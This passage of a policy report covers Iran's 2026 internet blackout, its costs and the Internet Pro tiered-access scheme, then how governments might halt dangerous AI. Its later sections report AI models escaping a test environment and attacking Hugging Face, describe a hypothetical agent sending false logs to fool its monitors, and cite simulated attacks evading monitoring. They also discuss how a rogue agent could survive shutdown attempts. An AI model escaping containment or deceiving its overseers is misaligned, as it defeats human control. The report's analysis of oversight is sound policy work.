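The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei at the start of the war. Connectivity fell to 4% of its normal level that day and to about 1% within a week. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days of blackout because the near-total collapse appears in their data on 1 March, while counts of 88 days start from the first day of the war.

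By 5 April, NetBlocks was calling the 2026 blackout the longest nationwide shutdown on record, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Whether it was depends on how a nationwide shutdown is defined. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, notes in *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* (2026) that Libya was offline for nearly six months in 2011. The Internet Society's data also include a national shutdown of 102 days. But Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya, and no country of its size had been cut off so thoroughly for so long.

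During the blackout, 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced, as in 2022, so Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka needed two other measurements to follow it. A daily scan of the whole internet, which normally detected about 935,000 Iranian devices, detected only 10,000–11,000 by late March. They also sent probes from five cities abroad to every announced Iranian block, and in April 96.9% of the blocks did not respond.

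Most of the devices that stayed reachable belonged to mobile operators' core systems, hosting companies and the state's backbone network. Some that appeared to stay online through the shutdown had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, delivers about 98% of its foreign traffic through servers in other countries, so its staying reachable doesn't show that the government had exempted it.

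The scans could also have made it look as if the government was relenting. The number of visible devices rose sevenfold between 6 April and 19 May, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the increase to gateway equipment that was sending empty replies from addresses with no device behind them. By contrast, the share of blocks that the probes could reach stayed at about 2% until 26 May, then jumped to about 10.5%. This figure understates how much service returned, because many networks ignore unsolicited probes even in normal times, but the sudden jump points to one central decision.

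Discarding traffic at the gateway also makes it easier for the government to sell or grant foreign access during a blackout. Withdrawing a network's routes cuts off everyone on it, but if the routes stay up, engineers can let chosen addresses through and drop the rest.

### What Iranian businesses lost

Most estimates of the blackouts' cost come from formulas or unexplained official figures, but some come from observations of actual harm. The head of Iran's union of internet businesses said online sales fell 80% during the January shutdown. Iranians made 185 million fewer electronic payments in the Iranian calendar month that ended on 20 January.

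The two figures suggest very different levels of damage. Iran's card network normally handles several billion payments a month, so the second figure is a fall of only a few per cent. The blackout covered less than half of that month, and most card payments are made in ordinary shops, whose terminals depend on the domestic network. Online sellers depend much more on Instagram, foreign advertising and customers who feel safe enough to order. The domestic network seems to have protected shops' card payments far better than online sales.

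Neither figure isolates the blackout's effect, because shopkeepers were also on strike, people were staying home to avoid the shooting, and the currency was collapsing. The 80% figure also comes from an organisation whose members were losing money, and no method was published for it.

Even firms that sold nothing online lost everyday tools such as Slack and Google Meet, and the loss of VPN connections disrupted company email and login verification. Some startups and game studios closed or dismissed their workers. Nobody has published a reliable count of the firms that failed. Many of them had already survived sanctions, a previous war and several shutdowns.

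Some of the people who lost most had very small businesses. Solmaz Eikder of Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian internet censorship, told DW in *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) that women in villages and small towns had sold dried fruit, handmade clothes and food online. She said many families depended on this income and lost it in the blackout. Sellers like these had little chance of qualifying for an exemption.

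### Internet access by rank

Iranian officials have worked on exemptions from internet restrictions for years. Under tiered access, the state gives people different levels of access depending on their job or security clearance. Filterwatch (2025) traces the policy back to proposals to unblock sites such as YouTube for academics. Between 2019 and 2021, the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, Iran's main internet policy body, drafted rules for a "legal VPN" that would unblock sites for approved users. Abolhassan Firouzabadi, then the council's secretary, defended the idea with the phrase "stratification for purification".

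The public disliked the idea of better internet access for insiders. Iran International's *Backlash grows over move toward 'class-based' internet in Iran* (2025) reported that many Iranians saw a step towards it in a vague by-law about protecting online businesses, which the council quietly issued in July 2025. That November, X began showing the country from which users connected, which exposed politicians and journalists who were reaching the blocked platform directly, without the VPNs that everyone else had to buy.

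The wartime blackout turned tiered access into a commercial product, Internet Pro. Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) describes how it works. Applicants need a business licence, a commercial card or similar proof of status, and apply through a telecoms operator, which checks that their national ID matches the SIM card's owner. Merchants may also have to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce. Approved users accept responsibility for how they use the connection, and their access is tied to a specific internet address, which makes everything they do traceable.

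Even these users can use only part of the internet. Three customers of one mobile operator told Filterwatch that by 4 April they could use WhatsApp because of "business needs", but could not use Telegram.

The government's spokeswoman, Fatemeh Mohajerani, outlined the scheme in late April, after 60 days of blackout. She said the Security Council had approved it "to preserve businesses" (Combs, 2026, *Iranian authorities announce 'Internet Pro scheme'*). The Chamber planned to invite 91,000 holders of commercial cards, less than 1% of the 10 million people the communications minister counted in the digital economy. Some cardholders employ many people, so the benefit would have spread further. But it would have gone first to importers, exporters and established companies, which are better placed to complain to ministers than small traders such as dried-fruit sellers.

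Like Russia's allowlist, Internet Pro reduced both the national loss and the political pressure that the loss created. It also brought in fees.

### Reports of a plan for permanent isolation

In January 2026 Filterwatch published what it described as a confidential government plan for "Absolute Digital Isolation". Under the plan, disconnection from the global internet would become the norm. Only people and organisations with security clearance could reach it, through a monitored allowlist, while everyone else would use the National Information Network.

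Later statements by officials support parts of this account. In February the intelligence chief of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to the supreme leader, confirmed plans to block foreign social media permanently. In May Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace and former head of state television, told an Iranian news site that Chinese equipment for permanent throttling was already in the country. RFE/RL reports that he said it would leave only select users with closely monitored access.

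Filterwatch also cites a 14 April article by the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, as evidence that Iran wanted to end public access to the global internet for good. Hashemi had written in general terms about "internet sovereignty" and stable communications. Six weeks later he was publicly defending a vote to reconnect the country, so permanent isolation was probably not his own aim. More likely, one powerful faction wanted it and the rest of the government had not fully accepted it.

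Hashemi's deputy, Ehsan Chitsaz, argued openly against it. On 9 May he said that copying China's domestic internet was "in no way feasible", because China has more than a billion people and a vast digital market. He also called long shutdowns a threat to national security. Amir Rashidi, of the US-based Miaan Group, thinks Iran is building its system more cheaply than China did, by adding restrictions to the network it already has. However, this approach does not help firms that need foreign customers and software.

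### The president against the security bodies

President Masoud Pezeshkian won the 2024 election after promising to relax internet restrictions. He chairs both the Security Council and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, yet for three months he could not get the internet restored.

The president's ministers were unusually open about their lack of control. On 15 April the science minister said the communications ministry faced "considerations beyond its authority". Gulf News' *Digital bomb* reported that the president's office called unequal access to the global internet unfair. The Security Council he chaired had nevertheless approved Internet Pro.

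On 12 May Pezeshkian set up the Special Headquarters for Organising and Governing the Country's Cyberspace, under First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref. DW reports that its official purpose was to reduce the "multiplicity of voices" in internet policy. Hardliners saw it as a way to bypass the two existing councils.

The new body voted on 25 May to restore international access, and Pezeshkian ordered the communications ministry to do so. Hashemi said the vote was nine to two, while other reports said nine to three. The strongest opponents were Peyman Jebelli, the head of state television, and Mohammad-Amin Aghamiri, the secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, according to Iran International's *Iran restores internet after 88-day blackout, keeps social media blocked* (2026). The president appoints the council's secretary, and Pezeshkian had chosen to keep Aghamiri.

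Fars, a news agency linked to the IRGC, at first argued that only the Security Council could lift restrictions the council had imposed. Within hours, Fars was calling reconnection a necessary technical and security decision that would have come "sooner or later" as the danger of cyberattacks eased.

Iran International's *Iran's partial internet return exposes rift inside ruling system* (2026) reported that four hardline members of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace took the matter to court. On 26 May the Administrative Justice Court suspended the order that had created Pezeshkian's headquarters. Engineers still reconnected the country that day, starting with fixed lines. NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of normal by that evening.

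The ministry could restore service because it controls the company that runs the gateway. The security bodies could have had the connection cut again but did not. Arab News' *Iran partially restores Internet access after months-long shutdown* (2026) quotes a member of parliament's national security commission who said the day before that the final decision rested with the Security Council, whose secretary was the hardliner Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr. Most plausibly, the council had agreed to the restoration or at least decided not to oppose it.

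### Why the blackout outlasted the ceasefire

A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, and the blackout continued for another 48 days. At the communications minister's daily rate, about $1.7 billion of the loss, more than half the total, came after the fighting stopped.

The authorities said the blackout prevented cyberattacks, protected officials from assassination and preserved public morale. A ceasefire doesn't remove the danger of cyberattacks or assassination. Spying continues during a truce, and Iran was still negotiating with the United States in late June. Israel and the United States had also killed scores of Iranian officials, so the people making the decision had reason to fear for their lives.

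Sarafraz rejected all three arguments. He said that some of the worst cyberattacks had come during shutdowns, that the blackout had not saved the officials who died, and that unequal access harmed morale more than foreign websites would. His first two points show that the blackout gave incomplete protection, but it may still have helped, since attacks might have been worse with the internet on. His criticism is still significant because it came from inside the council that makes internet policy.

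The government probably also kept the restrictions because it feared renewed protest. The economy was worse than when the January protests began, and the government had even more to hide. Habibinia describes videos of the January killings that surfaced only after the internet returned. ACLED points out that the restrictions began with the protests, not the war, so the war is unlikely to have been the only reason for keeping them.

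Iran's decision-making process favoured delay. The Security Council had imposed the blackout, so Pezeshkian's opponents could prolong it by doing nothing, and an official who allowed reconnection could expect blame for the next assassination or cyberattack. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not appeared in public since his father's death, so a president trying to overrule the security agencies had no visible arbiter to appeal to.

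The authorities may have used the extra weeks to prepare a more controlled internet. A source in Iran's communications sector told Habibinia that the Security Council had set conditions for reopening, including changes to make foreign access "far more manageable and controllable". The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it fits what users found after the restoration.

### Whether cost ended it

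People who pushed for reconnection constantly cited the shutdown's economic cost, which suggests that the losses added to the pressure to restore access. The Chamber of Commerce publicised the losses, and AFP reported that Pezeshkian's administration was impatient to end a measure so damaging to the economy. Without those losses, Pezeshkian, a weakened president, would have had less reason to challenge the security bodies in public.

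The government already knew roughly what a day offline cost before it imposed the wartime blackout. There is no evidence that the daily loss suddenly rose in late May, when the internet returned. Economic pressure may have built up gradually as firms ran out of cash, but nobody measured this. The known changes in May were political and technical. Pezeshkian had created a body in which he had a majority, the truce had held for weeks, and the Security Council had reportedly obtained better tools for control.

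The shutdown's economic cost was probably necessary for the restoration of internet access, but not sufficient. It gave one part of the government a motive to reconnect, and reconnection became possible once the other part no longer thought it was too dangerous.

The evidence that cost shaped the form of the shutdowns is stronger. The authorities spared fixed lines in 2022, kept domestic services running in June 2025 and from March to May 2026, and created Internet Pro so that selected firms could trade. The exception was January 2026, when, during the most dangerous days for the government, it also cut the domestic network it had built to limit the damage from shutdowns.

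Exemptions could also do only so much to make a blackout tolerable. Internet Pro covered some of the most influential firms, but it angered the public and gave Pezeshkian's officials an argument about fairness as well as money. The government reconnected the general public about a month after announcing Internet Pro.

### After the restoration

Iranians did not get back the internet they had before January. Reports differed on whether the order promised to restore conditions from before January or only those from before the war, when an allowlist and heavy filtering were already in place. NetBlocks reported that WhatsApp, which had worked before the shutdowns, now required circumvention tools. In early June, ACLED said that connections were extremely slow and that many of the VPNs people had relied on no longer worked or cost too much.

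Internet Pro continued after the blackout that had justified it. During renewed slowdowns in August, one user said in a message republished by Gooya News (2026) that only Internet Pro customers could connect, at ten times the usual cost. Power cuts may have caused some of these slowdowns, but if the government can slow ordinary connections whenever it likes, it has a reason to keep selling better ones. In October, Freedom House lowered Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda (2026), RFE/RL's Persian service. That put Iran level with China and Myanmar at the bottom of the ranking.

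Members of parliament have meanwhile tried to tighten internet controls by law. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* (2026) reported that a draft bill presented by September would increase censorship and limit access, and that critics said it resembled an earlier bill parliament had abandoned after a public outcry. In late October the Tehran newspaper *Etemad* reported that a special parliamentary committee was reviewing new internet controls, according to Galestan's *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (2026), published on the website of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group.

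The political establishment is divided over how far to go. Parliament is also divided over a separate bill against foreign "infiltration". The speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, supports that bill but has warned against measures that could "lock up" the country, according to Sharifi in *'Infiltration' Bill Exposes Iran's Internal Divisions Over Wartime Security Crackdown*.

Protests returned in November 2026. *SIMMERING ANGER*, published by the American Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, describes local demonstrations by pensioners, workers, students and business owners over fuel shortages and unpaid wages, with inflation above 83%. *Iran's Truckers Defy Official Denials as Strikes Spread* (Galestan, 2026) reports that lorry drivers in several cities were on strike for a second day on 23 November. The opposition group that publishes Galestan's articles wants to overthrow the government and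 has reason to exaggerate unrest, so the size of the strike is uncertain. The complaints are much like those that began the protests of December 2025. The government can now use Internet Pro and finer filtering before resorting to a blackout, but in January it switched off the domestic network it had for the same purpose.

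## What governments have planned and done about dangerous AI systems

Since 2011, governments have ordered shutdowns because of what protesters, rebels, foreign armies or exam cheats might do. There is no public record of any government cutting off its country's internet because of an AI system. The evidence on whether officials would do so comes from crisis exercises, emergency powers and a few much smaller restrictions.

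A government that feared an AI system could respond in three ways. It could cut the national internet, as Iran did. It could disconnect the cables or power to particular data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. Or it could order a company to stop developing a model or offering it to customers.

| Response | What stops working | Closest real case by early December 2026 |
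|---|---|---|
| Cutting the national internet | Nearly everything online | None because of AI |
| Isolating data centres | Everything in those buildings, including unrelated services | None on public record |
| Stopping a model | One company's product | A US order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models |

A government willing to stop a model may still refuse to cut the national internet, which would cost far more.

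### RAND's crisis exercises

In spring 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, began asking officials and analysts to act out an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, each with different players. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

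The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computers worldwide and have started taking over factories.

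In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they doubted that the government could do this. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the many companies that own them. Some thought that off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an attacker who controlled a machine's software could ignore a remote command.

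The players expected their emergency measures to seriously affect the economy and society, and they asked for better estimates of those effects. Smith and colleagues give no figure for the losses, so the exercises don't show how large a loss the players would have accepted.

The best response depended on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players looked for measures that would be worthwhile in either case. One was to isolate data centres that might be compromised. This probably appealed to them because it is limited and officials can reverse it if they are wrong. The players were also more willing to accept disruptive measures when they feared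 further attacks.

Role-play is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. The players had no voters or businesses to answer to and didn't have to follow the usual positions of the offices they represented. Current and former officials filled all 11 places in the fourth exercise but only 6 of the 39 in the other three, where most players were analysts. The scenario also removed some of the hardest uncertainty, because people had died before the first discussion and the players knew by the second half that an AI was responsible. Real officials might face weeks of disputed evidence and no deaths.

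The findings come from RAND analysts' notes on the discussions, not from recorded votes. The findings about what the players thought the government couldn't do are more convincing, because four different groups raised the same doubts.

### Shutting down the global internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a later paper by one of the RAND researchers, examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe. It considers a global internet shutdown as one of three last resorts and assesses three ways to carry it out.

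The first option is to make the largest backbone companies withdraw their routes, as operators in Gabon did within their own country in 2019. If all the backbone companies did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of almost all of them at the same moment, and many are based abroad.

Attacking the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier, because only twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of that system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. However, other servers keep copies of the address records, so many lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers went down. An AI that had stored the addresses would not need to look them up.

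Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and hundreds of submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still take other routes, including satellites and private cables.

A global internet shutdown would badly disrupt payments, public safety and the control systems of power and water plants. Vermeer expects massive economic harm but does not estimate it in dollars. Even a successful shutdown would only contain a dangerous AI system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

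These obstacles matter less for a single country, especially one with a central gateway like Iran's. The United States has no such gateway, though Vermeer thinks that forcing every American backbone company to withdraw its routes might isolate the country. That would help only if the AI had not yet crossed the border.

Vermeer does not assess local measures, but he suggests that if officials know where the AI is running, cutting power to a group of data centres would be better than his most destructive option, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space. This is close to what the players preferred. But most data centres have backup generators, so officials would have to shut off both the generators and the grid supply.

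### Legal powers to disconnect networks

The main American power to shut down communications is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress extended to wired communications in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The president can close radio stations, which probably include mobile phone towers, after proclaiming a national emergency. To close wired facilities, which carry most internet traffic, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. An AI with no state behind it would fit that condition poorly, so whether closing wired facilities was legal, as well as whether it was wise, could depend on who was to blame.

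No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, and an attempt to modernize the section failed. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on the owners of critical infrastructure. Lieberman defended it by pointing out that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime. Opponents called it an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president broader powers, which their bill would narrow.

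A few weeks after Egypt went offline in January 2011, the senators introduced a new version of their bill, with a clause stating that no official had the authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither bill.

American officials have narrower powers too. Since 2006 the federal government has had a procedure for asking mobile companies to switch off service in an area, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. A 2025 Texas law requires many large new electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets utilities disconnect them when the grid is short of power. The law is meant to prevent power cuts for everyone else, and it does not authorise anyone to disconnect a data centre because of what an AI is doing.

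China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets authorities restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves. The government had already kept Xinjiang offline for ten months before the law existed. Rules from 2023 also let regulators suspend generative AI services that break the law.

In the European Union, national governments hold most of the power over networks. France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots in 2024. France's highest administrative court later ruled the block unlawful, but accepted that a temporary one could be legal in exceptional circumstances if no lesser measure was available. At EU level, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission since August 2026 to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European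 market. The provider could still run the model elsewhere.

Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the telecoms regulator to suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them. Both laws are broad enough to cover an AI emergency, although Parliament passed them with other dangers in mind.

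### The order against two Anthropic models

The largest government action against an AI model so far took effect in one evening. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order covered use anywhere outside the United States and use by foreigners inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

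The government was worried about cyberattacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

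The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for and fixing security risks, DW reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that companies could lose service wherever they had built the models into their software. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to one of those or to a competitor's, whereas a shop in Iran that loses its internet connection has no such substitute.

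The order shows that a government can quickly stop a model that one company runs on its own computers, but it is poor evidence that officials will accept large losses. Officials may not have expected the order to cut off Americans, and most of the cost fell on Anthropic and its customers. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, so the danger may not have been the only motive. And officials feared that people would misuse the models, not that the models had escaped human control.

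### Bills for emergency shutdowns

An incident closer to loss of control followed in July. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was strengthening the protections around its tests. The publicly reported response in Washington was a bill rather than a shutdown order.

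On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu used the name that critics had given the 2010 bill, but this one would apply to AI systems, not the internet. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

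Roll Call reports that a company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If a model earned the company more than that each day, paying the penalty could be cheaper than obeying, at least until a court intervened.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In November, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let federal officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The same week, California's government published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In 2024, the state's governor had vetoed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI)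 notes that none of the November proposals was law by 23 November, and that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would count as an emergency.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions of loss of control vary so widely that officials could raise false alarms or miss early warnings. One Senate bill's definition includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could describe many ordinary software faults.

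Stix and colleagues suggest separating minor deviations from serious but containable loss of control. They base the line on the amount of economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event. This would prevent overreaction to small faults. But officials who waited for that much damage would act late, so they would have to rely on a forecast to act earlier.

For now, companies are more likely than governments to notice a problem first. OpenAI's staff must pause an AI agent's activity after an alert unless they can determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. A shutdown law is of little use during an attack that no one has detected. Axios also reports that powerful AI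 systems run on many computers at once, so switching off one machine would not stop them.

### Restrictions because of AI so far

Several governments have blocked or restricted a chatbot. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian software developers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks also rose. People adapted within days, much as Russians did when their government blocked foreign platforms.

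In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to create sexualised fake images of real people. These are the closest cases to an internet shutdown over AI, though both countries blocked only that one service.

Chinese companies imposed an even smaller restriction in June 2025 during the university entrance exam, for which more than 13 million pupils had registered. Bloomberg reported that firms including Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot switched off chatbot features that answer questions from photographs. The firms told users they were protecting the fairness of the exam, and it is unclear whether officials had ordered this. Iraq shuts down the internet nationwide for the same purpose, but China could use a narrower measure because a few large companies control the main chatbots.

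## Whether governments would accept similar losses to stop an AI threat

The US order against Anthropic took two models offline for less than three weeks. Iran's wartime blackout disconnected most of the country for 86 days. The history of shutdowns nevertheless suggests an argument that governments would do far more against an AI system they feared:

1. Rulers who fear for their own power accept large losses for the public.
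2. They act on weak evidence, and their orders take effect within hours.
3. Elected governments also accept large losses to fight a threat that isn't political, as they did during the pandemic in 2020.
4. Officials could come to believe that an AI system was as dangerous as a revolt or a pandemic.
5. They would have a way to stop it that they expected to work.
6. The cost to the people deciding would be small compared with what they stood to lose.

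Therefore, governments would accept losses on the scale of the largest shutdowns to stop a dangerous AI system.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may need to experience an emergency before they take the danger seriously enough to consider halting AI development. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a halt would be easier than people expect because so few companies can make AI chips. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, doubts that rival states would ever stop AI development together.

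### Fear, weak evidence and speed

Myanmar's generals and Iran's security bodies accepted national losses in the billions, but most of those losses fell on other people. Iran's decision to cut its domestic network in January 2026 is the best evidence that frightened rulers will also give up something they need themselves.

These shutdowns are a good guide to how governments would respond to an AI system only if the system threatens the rulers. An autocrat would probably block a chatbot that helped dissidents organise as readily as he would block WhatsApp. An AI agent that was robbing banks or attacking hospitals would endanger the public before it endangered the rulers. Officials would then be trying to avoid a disaster and the blame for it, which is a weaker motive than avoiding the prison or death that some rulers expect if they lose power.

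Governments have often ordered shutdowns on little evidence. Uganda's government cut the internet before any unrest began, and most of Russia's initial mobile cuts did not coincide with a drone attack. The US order of June 2026 also rested on evidence that outsiders couldn't check. Newsday reported that the letter to Anthropic did not specify the national security concerns. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

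That order affected only one company. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models, LBC reported. The government did not apply it that widely, so the case shows only that officials will act on disputed evidence when the measure is narrow.

How quickly a government can shut down an AI system depends on whether the company cooperates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, yet Anthropic obeyed it the same evening. If a company refused, officials would have to force it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough, and that the realistic way to compel a company is through the courts.

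### The pandemic comparison

In 2020 elected governments closed shops, schools and borders to slow a disease that did not particularly threaten their hold on office. World output fell by about 3% that year, according to the International Monetary Fund. National output fell by about 2% in the United States, 4% in Germany and 10% in Britain, and by about 6% in India in the year to March 2021. By comparison, Iran's wartime blackout probably cost 1–2% of a year's GDP.

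The restrictions caused only part of these falls, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, but legal orders explained only 7 of those 60 percentage points. Asger Andersen and colleagues compared spending by bank customers in Denmark and Sweden. It fell by 29% in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, and by 25% in Sweden, which mostly did not, so the Danish lockdown seems to have added about 4 points.

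In both studies, the rules account for roughly an eighth of the fall. US output in 2020 was about 4% lower than it would have been with ordinary growth. If the rules caused an eighth of that shortfall, they cost about 0.5% of GDP, or roughly $100 billion. This figure is very rough because visits to shops are not the same as output. Comparing neighbouring areas also misses the effects of national measures that applied to both, and of any alarm that a lockdown order caused outside the area it covered.

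Ministers had no such studies when they made their decisions, and the losses they expected matter more here than the losses the rules turned out to cause. On 14 April 2020 Britain's official budget forecaster published a scenario in which output fell by 13% that year, assuming a three-month lockdown. Two days later the government extended the lockdown. The extension is good evidence that an elected government will accept a very large expected loss, even though the disease would have caused some of the 13% fall.

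Governments also acted before the worst of the pandemic. Italy's prime minister locked down the whole country on 9 March 2020, when fewer than 500 people there had died of COVID-19. But hospitals in the north were already overflowing, and doctors could test patients and count cases. In an AI emergency, officials might not have evidence that is as easy to count.

The pandemic also made restrictions politically easier in ways that an AI threat might not. Most other countries were closing at the same time, so a government had less reason to fear that foreign competitors would gain from its lockdown. Governments compensated many of those who lost money, and the US Congress approved roughly $5 trillion in relief. A government that halted AI could also pay compensation, but other countries might not join it.

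### Whether officials would agree that there was a threat

Ministers can see a protest and usually know what the protesters want, but an AI system that had escaped control might look like a software fault, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. In RAND's exercises, the best response depended on whether the players blamed China or an AI that nobody controlled.

Colgan and colleagues warn that people may take too long to agree that they have lost control of an AI system. The system itself could cause some of this disagreement. In their example, an AI agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending false activity logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

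The June 2026 order shows that governments don't always wait for agreement, but false alarms become a serious problem when each response is expensive. Suppose only one of ten similar-looking alarms is real. Responding to all ten with a $30 billion measure would cost $300 billion for each real threat. If officials can begin by isolating one building for $10 million, ten responses would cost $100 million. Disputed evidence is therefore a much stronger objection to a national halt than to a small one.

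Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, modelled on the rules that suspend stock trading when prices fall too fast. With these, a cabinet would not have to agree during a crisis. He considers them generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

### Why cutting the internet would not stop a model

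An Iranian-style blackout would not switch off an AI model, even if a government were willing to bear the cost. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Computers in a data centre load the weights into their chips' memory and use them to calculate answers to users' questions. The file, the chips and the cables between them are all inside the data centre, which has its own supply of electricity and cooling.

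If a government cut the public internet, customers' requests would stop reaching AI data centres and many of the chips there would become idle. But an AI agent that already had a task could keep working with the files and programs inside its data centre. Large cloud companies also connect their data centres with private fibre, which would keep working if the government cut only mobile data and home broadband. In a country with a national intranet, the agent might even stay connected to domestic banks and ministries.

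Network cuts could still help to contain an AI system by stopping it from copying itself elsewhere or attacking other computers. Engineers would need to cut the data centre's own connections, including the private ones, but the public could stay online. A nationwide blackout would add little if the engineers succeeded, and it would hamper the response.

To stop the model itself, someone has to end the program, switch off the computers or cut their power. Colgan and colleagues put cutting grid power last on a list of six responses because it is the least precise and the most expensive. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Emergency electricity orders can encourage this. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that authorised a US electricity distributor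 to move large users onto backup supplies if necessary.

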